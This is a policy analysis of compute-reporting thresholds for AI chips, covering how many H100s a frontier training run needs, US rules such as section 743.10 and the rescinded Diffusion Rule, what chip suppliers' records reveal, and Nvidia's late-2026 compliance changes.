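Twelve million TPP is still enough to train a capable model. The draft treaty puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that was close to the frontier in early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s (about 12 million TPP) could perform that training in about five months.

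The next table shows how many H100s a run of 10^26 operations needs under other assumptions.

| Length of run | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 130,000 | 97,500 | 78,000 |
| 90 days | 43,300 | 32,500 | 26,000 |
| 180 days | 21,700 | 16,200 | 13,000 |
| 365 days | 10,700 | 8,000 | 6,400 |

The largest figure is about twenty times the smallest. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve every figure, stretching the range to a factor of forty. Most of the variation comes from training time. A regulator can guess utilisation fairly well, since no developer wants to waste expensive chips, but it can't tell how long a developer is willing to wait.

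The executive order's cluster threshold did not account for longer training runs. A cluster at that threshold, 10^20 operations per second, could reach the order's model threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilisation. A developer willing to take three months needed a third as many chips, so it would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

To catch every company that could perform 10^26 operations within a year, a regulator should assume a patient and efficient developer. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, that developer needs about 3,200 H100s, or 50 million TPP. The Texas cloud company would be above this threshold even if its 4,000 chips were H100s. So would many companies that never train a large model, and the regulator would have to accept their reports in order to miss fewer of the companies that do. A developer that trains for a full year also risks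 rivals releasing something better before the run ends. A threshold somewhat above 50 million TPP would therefore miss only developers that were unusually patient or had a strong reason to hide.

### Existing stock or new purchases

A threshold can apply to everything a company holds or only to what it buys in a given period. The executive order covered possession as well as acquisition, so a company that had bought its chips years earlier would still have had to report them. BIS's proposed rule to implement the order (Federal Register, 2024) would have required quarterly reports on the past three months and on plans for the next six. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them, so it could not have stopped reporting by briefly moving some chips elsewhere.

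Suppliers can apply a threshold on purchases more easily than one on total holdings, because they know what they have shipped but not what the customer already owned. However, a buyer can stay under a yearly purchase limit and still accumulate a large stock. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders let a buyer acquire up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,699 H100s, in each calendar year. After three years the buyer could have had about 5,100 H100s without needing a licence. It could also have bought one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, which a limit over any twelve consecutive months would have prevented.

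WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new 12 million TPP threshold "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much in a low-volume order. The comparison is a fair guide to how many companies will need licences. But the older figure limited a year's purchases, while the new one applies to the computing power certain customers can use at a given time, regardless of when the data centre bought the chips.

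A threshold on the number of chips a company holds has to account for chips it no longer has. Under the Diffusion Rule's country limits, chips stopped counting once they failed, moved away, changed hands or were lost. BIS had good reason to subtract failed chips, but subtracting lost ones creates a bad incentive. If an importer smuggled 1,000 chips to China and recorded them as lost, the country would gain room for 1,000 more. A regulator that relies on suppliers could instead add up all sales to a company and assume the company still has the chips until it proves otherwise. That would overstate the holdings of honest companies, but they have the scrap and resale records to correct the figure.

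### One site or several

The executive order counted only machines in a single data centre that were connected, directly or through other machines, by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The 2024 proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking cutoff to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The network test excluded collections of machines that could not easily train one model together. The single-site test was easier to get around, because a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would have had no reportable cluster when counting 16-bit operations, even if a fast cable connected the sites.

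The November 2026 rule also covers "linked data centers". Katten explains that these are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, and that a digital link is enough. Holland & Knight says they operate as a single pooled resource. Covering them makes it much harder to avoid the threshold by building several small sites.

Counting GPUs across sites that work together makes the count harder for a supplier. An invoice for 300 servers shows where they are going, but not whether the customer's software will pool them with machines in another country. Cloud companies also copy data between sites for ordinary reasons, such as surviving a power cut, so the supplier has to ask how the sites work together and judge the answer.

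A regulator could avoid these questions by counting all the chips a company owns, wherever they are. The supplier would no longer need to know about cables or software. But a bank with 50 chips in each of 40 offices would count the same as a laboratory with 2,000 in one room, although only the laboratory could easily train a large model. If the rule only requires a report, I expect including the bank would do little harm.

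### One company or the whole group

A company can also split its chips among subsidiaries. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS counted the computing power of each large approved data centre company together with that of all its parents and subsidiaries. But the exemption for small orders applied to each "individual ultimate consignee", meaning the legal entity that owns the chips. Under that wording, ten sister companies could apparently have bought a total of about 17,000 H100s a year without any of them exceeding its own allowance.

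The November 2026 rule classifies a company by its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres must also check for indirect ownership and control. National Law Review reports that BIS says this is to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Control is harder to establish than ownership. A shareholder with 30% of a company may run it in practice, and a supplier may have no document that shows this.

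BIS has not settled whether a data centre should add together the computing power it provides to different customer groups. If a data centre in Japan gives three unrelated Chinese companies access to 5 million TPP each, the total of 15 million exceeds the threshold, but no single customer does. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies within the [November rule's] scope" receive at a data centre, which suggests adding all three. Katten advises clients to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group, which suggests counting each group separately. Until BIS decides, a cautious data centre would use the combined total.

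### Orders split among suppliers

The Diffusion Rule dealt with orders split among suppliers by making the buyer account for all of them. Before an exporter could use the small-order exemption, the buyer had to certify that it had not received 26.9 million TPP that year from all exporters combined, and that the new order would not take it over that limit. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export.

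Suppose a buyer orders 600 H100s from each of three exporters. Each order is 9.5 million TPP, so the first two come to 19 million and the buyer can truthfully certify both. The third would bring the total to 28.5 million. If the buyer lies on the third certificate, that exporter cannot tell, because it has not seen the other two orders. BIS would receive all three certificates and could add up the orders, but perhaps only a month after the last chips had left.

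The exemption also excluded sales through distributors, so every exporter at least knew which company would own the chips. Without that restriction, a buyer could have ordered through several resellers, and the certificates might have carried different names.

BIS can also collect the individual sales and add them up itself. The monthly reports under the November 2026 rule must list the product, quantity, TPP and date of each transaction, and the parties and their ultimate parents, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can use the parents' names to combine sales to sister companies that no supplier would have connected. The calculation is simple if suppliers identify each parent consistently.

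If reporting every sale is too much work, a regulator can require reports only for sales above a minimum size, set well below the threshold for holdings. If the minimum were the Diffusion Rule's notice level of 3.2 million TPP per shipment, about 200 H100s, a buyer could reach the 12 million TPP threshold, or 760 H100s, with four unreported shipments. Assembling 32,500 H100s would take more than 160. A minimum therefore works much better against a secret frontier laboratory than against a small cluster.

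### How thresholds age

The 12 million TPP threshold equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s, by National Law Review's count. Crossing it takes 95 eight-chip H100 servers but only four of Nvidia's newer racks, which hold 72 B300s each. Three of those racks come to 11.7 million TPP, so a buyer can stay below the threshold by stopping there and give up very little computing power.

As chips improve, companies cross a fixed TPP threshold without adding any. A firm that replaces 400 H100s one for one with B300s goes from 6.3 million TPP to 21.6 million, and would now have to report under a 12 million TPP threshold. Over several chip generations, a threshold that once applied to a few large developers will also cover universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

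A threshold based only on chip count becomes outdated in the opposite way. The number of companies with 5,000 chips may grow slowly, but the computing power a company can have without reporting rises with each chip generation.

Whether a regulator should raise a TPP threshold over time depends on what it wants to monitor. To watch only the leading developers, it has to raise the threshold as their clusters grow. If it is worried about a particular dangerous ability, it has no reason to raise the threshold just because more companies cross it, and may even need to lower it as algorithms improve.

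The Diffusion Rule raised the limit for its largest buyers on a fixed schedule. An approved company from outside the closest US allies could have had 633 million TPP in any one country in early 2025, 4.27 billion by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS aimed to keep these companies about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The schedule gave companies certainty, but it depended on that forecast. The late-2026 allowance equals about 270,000 H100s, which could perform roughly 8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Anthropic trained some of its frontier models that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the allowance looks too generous for its purpose.

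The executive order told the Commerce Department to regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. This lets the threshold change in response to unexpected developments, but only if officials revise it. BIS kept the 10^20 figure in its 2024 proposal.

Low thresholds become outdated fastest because the smallest machine on sale soon exceeds them. Measured by TPP, a single server with eight B300s equals about 27 H100s, so the draft treaty's limit of 16 would already require the server's owner to move it into a monitored facility.

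## The few suppliers and what their records contain

A regulator can count chips cheaply through suppliers only if a handful of companies make most of the sales. By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and for over 66% of the AI computing power in use worldwide. Google shipped the second most, mostly TPUs for its own data centres. Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares. All five companies except Huawei are American.

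A rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss about a third of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's share is lower than the 90% that Sastry and colleagues cited because their figure covered only data-centre GPUs, not TPUs or Amazon's chips.

The table gives the latest volumes that the companies have disclosed or Epoch AI has estimated. The figure for Google's chips comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

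| Designer | Volume | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| Google | About 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s | Google, and now outside customers such as Anthropic |
| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equal to about 930,000 H100s | Anthropic, which rents them from Amazon |
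| AMD | Over $5 billion of AI GPU sales in 2024, about a twentieth of Nvidia's | Cloud companies such as Microsoft |
| Huawei | About 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equal to about 530,000 H100s | Chinese companies |
| Cambricon | About 110,000 chips in 2025, equal to about 29,000 H100s | Chinese companies |

Epoch AI thinks all other designers together account for less than 10% of the world's stock. Google's share has probably grown since 2025. Its TPU shipments in that quarter of 2026 provided about a fifth as much computing power as all the designers in the table sold in 2025.

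Outsiders have to estimate most of these numbers, and their estimates can be far off. The 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* typically span a factor of two. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from data centre evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI underestimated the number of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 million against the company's figure of 3 million. Each company could have given a regulator its figure from its own records.

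### The companies behind the designers

The American designers depend on an even smaller group of manufacturers. TSMC makes nearly all of their chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind. They ship it to TSMC, which puts it beside the processor in one package.

A regulator checking the designers' totals would learn more from packaging and memory records than from wafer counts. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. Most wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines go into phones and other products rather than AI chips.

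The amount of memory a chip designer buys sets an upper limit on how many chips it can make. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and an H200 has 141, so 141 million gigabytes would be enough for one million H200s or about 1.76 million H100s. The limit is therefore loose unless an inspector knows which models the designer was making. If the designer reported selling far fewer chips than its memory purchases allowed, the inspector could ask where the rest of the memory went, though it may be in a warehouse.

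The buyers are concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Governments already know that these five have enormous numbers of chips, so a reporting threshold is most useful for the other 29%. The world stock equals about 20 million H100s, so that share is 5.8 million. That is enough for at most about 7,700 holders at the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, or 1,800 at 50 million TPP. The real numbers must be much lower because some holders have far more than the minimum, so a supplier-based register of large holders would be a manageable size.

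### What each supplier knows at the moment of sale

To fill an order, a seller has to know which chips the customer wants, how many, who will pay and where to send them, but it doesn't have to know who will use them.

| Supplier | Product and quantity | Direct buyer | Billing and shipping addresses | Final user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chips or boards, by model | Usually a server maker, sometimes a cloud company | The server maker's office and its factory | Known for the largest buyers, often unknown for others |
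| Foundry | Wafers and packaged chips, by design | The designer or its manufacturing partner | The designer's office and the next factory | Unknown |
| Server maker | Complete servers or racks, with serial numbers | A cloud company, another business or a distributor | The buyer's office and a data centre or warehouse | Known if the buyer uses the servers itself or names its customer |
| Distributor | Servers or boards | Usually a reseller | The reseller's office and its warehouse, or its customer's site | Seldom known |

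The foundry receives design files that describe the chip's physical layout in detail (IAPS, *How AI Chips Are Made*), so it knows the product better than anyone except the designer. However, it can't tell where the chips will end up.

Nvidia's chips are usually sold at least twice before they reach a data centre. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centres and cloud providers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). A 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI put fully assembled servers at 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro built or sold most of the rest.

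Nvidia's invoice for the Texas cloud company's 4,000 chips would list the server maker's name, the address of its accounts department and the address of a factory. If the factory has orders from ten customers that month, Nvidia may not know which chips will go to Texas. The server maker's invoice would show 500 servers, the cloud company's billing address and the site in Texas. If the server maker also records which chips it put in each server, a regulator can use the serial numbers to connect the two invoices.

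Without serial numbers, a regulator could count the same chips twice. Nvidia and the server maker would each report the same 4,000 chips, and adding the two reports would give 8,000. The simplest solution is to count only the last sale before installation and use the designer's report as a check. The rule would also need to define "delivery". When Amazon said that 1.4 million chips had "landed", Epoch AI couldn't tell whether they were running or had merely arrived.

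Huang said Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls but knows very little about where its chips go after that, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. He told the senators that smuggled chips come "from our customers' customers' customer", as reported in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He was defending a company under suspicion, so he had a reason to stress how little it knew.

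Other evidence suggests that Nvidia knows a fair amount about its larger end customers and can often find out who has its chips when it has a reason to. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia frequently tells investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from large cloud providers, which requires it to attribute sales to them. Nvidia has also warned specialist cloud companies to limit their Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. It inspected a Malaysian data centre used by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and stopped supplying the company after its inspectors could not open some of the boxes.

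Server makers are in the best position to name the first holder. In November 2026, reports emerged that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips had turned up in Shanghai. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped those units to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Gigabyte could trace particular machines to the customer that received them, as a reporting rule would require, but its records didn't show what happened to them afterwards.

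A supplier's billing records can also name a company that doesn't use the chips. Broadcom, which helps other firms make their own AI chips, has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If investors own such chips and lease them to a laboratory, the invoice may name a financing company instead of the laboratory. A report would need separate fields for the owner, the site and the user.

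### How US law reaches chips made abroad

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and many are installed in servers there and then shipped to a third country without entering the United States. BIS can still regulate many of those sales through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some foreign-made goods.

For AI chips, the rule has three main conditions. The chip, or the computer that contains it, must be powerful enough to be on the export-control list. It must also be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories rely on American design software and machines, so the best chips nearly always meet this condition. The chip must also be going to a place that BIS has listed, or to a buyer headquartered in one. If a sale meets all three conditions, a seller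 in Taipei needs the same licence as one in California.

In 2020 BIS used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, although neither company is American. As a result, Huawei's AI chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei kept using processor dies from TSMC until BIS tightened the controls again. It presumably got them through buyers that TSMC did not connect with Huawei. A foundry may therefore fail to recognise a customer that it is legally required to refuse.

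The rule provides jurisdiction for a reporting threshold but doesn't itself require a report. BIS can attach licensing and record-keeping duties to chips the rule covers, and those duties can apply to foreign server makers. The third condition leaves gaps, because a sale between two companies in countries BIS hasn't listed may fall outside the rule. BIS could extend the list, but allied governments would probably object to American paperwork for sales between their own companies. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so a rule for the chips in Texas would need a different legal basis.

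Enforcement abroad is also harder, even where BIS has jurisdiction. BIS can't search an office in Taipei without the local government's help. Its main leverage is that it can cut off a company that breaks the rules from American designers' chips, which every server maker continues to need. The designers have similar leverage through their contracts. Nvidia already makes its direct customers promise to follow export controls, and it could make them promise to report their own sales as well.

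### Companies that design their own chips

Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. It designs those chips and installs most of them in its own data centres. If only companies that sell AI chips to others had to report, the largest holder might therefore report nothing. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips for their own use. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed hundreds of thousands of its chips, though most are probably much weaker than an H100.

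Companies that use custom chips usually still buy them from a supplier, though the sale happens earlier than regulators might expect. Google designs the general architecture of the TPU, and Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom, an American company that issues ordinary invoices. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $12,000 for each seventh-generation TPU. Meta also uses Broadcom, which began shipping OpenAI's first chip in 2026. Just six custom-chip customers accounted for most of a 221% rise in Broadcom's AI chip revenue, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*.

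A rule that defined a supplier as anyone who delivers finished AI chips to another company would cover Broadcom and, through it, most of Google's chips. Broadcom's records may be better than Nvidia's for enforcing a reporting threshold, because the companies that buy directly from Broadcom usually use the chips themselves.

Amazon is harder to cover because it bought a chip design company, Annapurna Labs, and does much more of the work itself. Marvell and Alchip help it, but they have a smaller role than Broadcom has at Google. If neither sells Amazon the finished chip, the nearest outside record is at the foundry, TSMC, which could report how many Trainium chips it packaged. The regulator would have to get everything else from Amazon.

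This weakens the check on Amazon's figures more than it weakens the search for large holders. Designing a competitive AI chip takes years and a lot of money, so the companies that do this are well known and easy to question. A secret laboratory would be far more likely to buy Nvidia's chips than to design its own. A regulator can use buyer reporting for companies like Amazon and compare the totals with TSMC's.

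The distinction between in-house chips and ordinary sales is also becoming less clear. In December 2025, Broadcom revealed that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion worth of Google's TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A supplier-reporting rule would treat those chips like any others because they go to an outside customer. An exemption for in-house chips would have to depend on who receives each batch, because the same design may now go to its owner or to someone else.

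### Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 400,000 Ascend 910B chips and 50,000 of the newer 910C in 2024, and about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025. Total output rose by about 80%, but computing power roughly tripled, from the equivalent of 180,000 H100s to 530,000. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C production in 2026, but from a starting figure of 300,000, half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

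The US Commerce Department put total Ascend production for 2025 at 200,000 chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. The research firm IDC's count of about 812,000 Huawei chips, which Tom's Hardware reported, is very close to Epoch AI's. American officials have no invoices from Huawei to check these estimates against.

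Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each with about a quarter of an H100's computing power. It aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, manufactures its chips. Alibaba and Baidu also have chip businesses.

The chip designers that Epoch AI tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Huawei accounted for at most about 5% of that and Cambricon for about 0.3%. American companies designed nearly all the rest. A few US suppliers therefore dominated the world market in 2025, but they were much less dominant in China. IDC put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% by number of chips, down from the 95% that Nvidia claimed before sanctions.

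Developers' use of Chinese chips is hard to measure. Hugging Face checked the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, that disclosed training on Ascend chips. DeepSeek has reportedly trained on them too, but its technical papers don't mention it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

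The United States claims some authority over Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning might deter a cloud company in Malaysia, but it won't get Huawei to hand over its customer list, so an American reporting rule would miss developers that rely on Chinese suppliers.

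Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling", in which buyers turn to suppliers outside the controls, among the risks of regulating computing power. A reporting rule gives buyers less reason to switch than a sales ban would. Switching would also be hard for now, because Huawei's yearly output would meet less than one month of the world's 2025 demand, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. If Chinese production grows quickly, foreign companies that want to avoid American reporting requirements will be able to buy Chinese chips instead.

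### What suppliers stand to lose

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in how governments treat its customers. China accounted for $17 billion of Nvidia's $130 billion revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). When the US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's sales to China in April 2025, the company expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock it had planned to sell there. Filing a report costs far less, but it could alert officials to a buyer they would rather Nvidia didn't supply.

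Nvidia has used its influence to keep sales open. Huang met President Trump and Republican senators in December 2025 and argued that Nvidia should offer China its most competitive permitted chips (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He said he supported export controls but thought they hadn't slowed China down. Senator Elizabeth Warren later accused him of lobbying to remove chip-export provisions from that year's defence bill (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Warren is one of his fiercest critics, and her accusation concerned sales restrictions, which cost a supplier much more than reporting does.

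Nvidia also resisted proposals to build tracking devices into AI chips, and said it doesn't put secret trackers in its products. A company can oppose such devices and still accept a reporting rule without contradicting itself. A hidden tracker might put off customers who fear surveillance or sabotage, while a sales report contains only information Nvidia already has.

Customers may also object to the report, because a large chip order reveals how fast a company plans to grow. Broadcom announced the $10 billion order a quarter before it named Anthropic as the customer, and it announced a $1 billion order from another customer without naming it. Sastry and colleagues warn that collecting such data could leak sensitive commercial and strategic information. The danger is greatest if rivals or foreign spies can get the data. American export-control law already keeps most information of this kind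 from the public, but a database of every large AI cluster would be an attractive target for hackers.

Suppliers are in a strong position to ask who will use their chips while chips are scarce. Most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, so a customer that refuses to name its end user can't easily buy elsewhere. A legal duty to ask would strengthen suppliers' position further, because a customer couldn't avoid the question by switching from Dell to Supermicro. If supply catches up with demand, a voluntary system will probably weaken before a mandatory one.

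Suppliers are more likely to undermine a reporting rule by avoiding information than by falsifying their records. They are often liable for a resale only if they knew of the buyer's plans, so knowing less can seem safer. Whoever brings a case also has to prove that the seller saw a warning sign and ignored it. A rule that required suppliers to ask for the final user's name, and to report any refusal to give it, would make it harder for them to avoid finding out who that user is.

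### Nvidia's compliance changes

On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance before Congress that week, Nvidia announced that it would tighten its controls. It will check customers' sites after delivery and require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It also backed legislation that would explicitly authorize the government's new rules on remote access. Nvidia had fought tracking proposals, so these changes are substantial, but it made them under heavy political pressure.

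Nvidia is also creating three senior posts: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security. The vice-president will lead a team that assesses the risks of products, services and customers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. The team could supply the information about final users that Nvidia's sales records often lack.

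Most of the dispute has been about who the compliance chief reports to. Nvidia announced the job on November 17, during Huang's brief absence, and said the compliance chief would report to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. When the board reinstated Huang on November 23, Nvidia said the chief would instead report to the board's corporate governance committee. A week later, it changed this again, to have the chief report to both Huang and the board, according to *Wanted* (2026).

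Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, said it is perfectly normal for a compliance officer to report to two bosses, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. In his view, what matters is which of the two can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay, and Nvidia has not explained this. He still thought the arrangement sent the wrong signal while an investigation involving Huang was still open. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, called the role "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive".

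That may prove too harsh, since nobody had the job yet and Nvidia said it was considering outside candidates. But there is reason to doubt that the company managed compliance well before. Lawmakers said Huang had told them that the general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Under Oath, Jensen Huang Says He Believes Nvidia Chips Are Being Smuggled* reported that Huang has said Nvidia complied with all export-control laws, and that the company has offered investigators its shipping information to help establish where chips went.

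Whom the compliance chief reports to could affect what the company tells a regulator. If a large customer won't say who uses its chips and the sales department wants to ship anyway, a compliance chief whose pay and job depend on the chief executive has a personal reason to accept a vague answer. BIS could reduce that pressure by requiring a named officer to sign each report and the company to notify BIS if that officer leaves. It could also compare Nvidia's reports with those of the server makers, whose compliance staff don't work for Huang.

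## The reporting duties written into law

In early December 2026, US law required suppliers to report some of the AI chips they sent abroad. It apparently didn't require them to report any chips they sold to American companies for use in the United States. Earlier rules and bills would have covered those chips, but none of them was in force.

Two statutes matter most. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president collect information from domestic industry. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

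| Instrument | Who reports | Quantity or event that triggers a report | How often | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Holder of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Left to the Commerce Department | Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |
| BIS proposed rule (2024) | Holder of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly | Defense Production Act | Never final |
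| Senators' framework (2024) | Seller or renter-out of chips | A "large" amount | Not specified | A new law | Never enacted |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Exporter, partly from buyers' certificates | Varied, from 3.2 million TPP in a shipment | By shipment or order | ECRA | Rescinded, never enforced |
| Section 743.9 (2025) | Foundry | No minimum | Quarterly | ECRA | In force |
| Section 743.10 (2026) | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | No minimum | Monthly | ECRA | In force |
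| Chip Security Act (bill) | Exporter | Credible sign of diversion or tampering | Promptly | ECRA, if enacted | Pending |

Penalties are much heavier under ECRA than under the Defense Production Act. Someone who wilfully ignores an information request under the Defense Production Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Under ECRA, the maximum civil fine is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators can also face a criminal fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the Texas cloud company's 4,000 chips would cost about $125 million, so a supplier that exported them unlawfully could face a civil fine of up to about $250 million.

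### Reports from the holder

Executive Order 14110 put the duty to report on the holder of a computing cluster. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose this duty but didn't say how often companies should report.

BIS ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed its quarterly reports that September. A company that reported any activity would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. Most of the questions were about models, including how the company trained them, who held the finished weights and how they performed in safety tests. A company that owned a cluster but trained nothing on it would have had little to add.

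Chip sellers would have reported nothing, so BIS could not easily have spotted a company that failed to report. The maximum fine was less than the price of one H100. The possible prison sentence was a more serious deterrent, but it applied only to wilful failures.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finalised the proposal. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could restore the duty without Congress. The next one could drop it just as easily, so an executive order is a poor basis for a record that a regulator needs to keep for many years.

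### Proposals aimed at sellers

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing AI from helping people carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Under it, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would have had to report large purchases or uses to a federal oversight body and vet their customers, especially foreign ones.

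The framework sensibly covered both sales and rentals, so a developer could not have avoided the report by renting chips instead of buying them. Its possible threshold, the executive order's figure, was less sensible because it describes a finished cluster of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, while a seller sees individual orders. A buyer could build a cluster of that size from orders that each fell far below the threshold.

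In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when Congress's term ended about two weeks later.

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule the next month. Exporters would have had to notify BIS of some shipments and pass on certificates in which buyers stated that they were within the yearly limit for small orders. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission abolished the exemption for small orders and the certificates it required, so nobody found out whether buyers would have filled them in honestly.

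### The monthly reports under section 743.10

The rule that rescinded it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, as a recent executive order requires. Its best-known part restricts data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Another part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

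That licence requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Section 743.10 of the export regulations sets out those requirements. According to National Law Review, each report must identify the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and give the ultimate destination, product, export-control classification, stock number, TPP, quantity and date.

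Reports are due by the first business day of the following month. Suppose the cloud company puts its 4,000 chips in Malaysia instead of Texas, and its server maker ships 300 servers on November 24 and 200 on December 3. The first report, for 2,400 chips, is due on December 1. The second, for 1,600, is due on January 4, 2027.

BIS's summary of the rule and the law firms' accounts of it give no minimum quantity for the five-country exclusion. A supplier that sends one eight-chip server to an American bank in Singapore therefore has to report it. Because section 743.10 covers transactions of any size, BIS can add up the sales and apply any threshold it likes afterwards, and a buyer gains nothing by splitting its orders.

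The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. If the Secretary added Japan, for example, suppliers would have to start reporting shipments to American companies there, with no need for a new law.

### Who has to file

Law firms have given different accounts of who must file. The summary of Katten's article says that US-headquartered recipients must report monthly, but the body says the exporter must file. WilmerHale puts the duty on the supplier. In Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), Torres Trade Law refers only to "parties relying on this exclusion", which could mean the supplier or the recipient.

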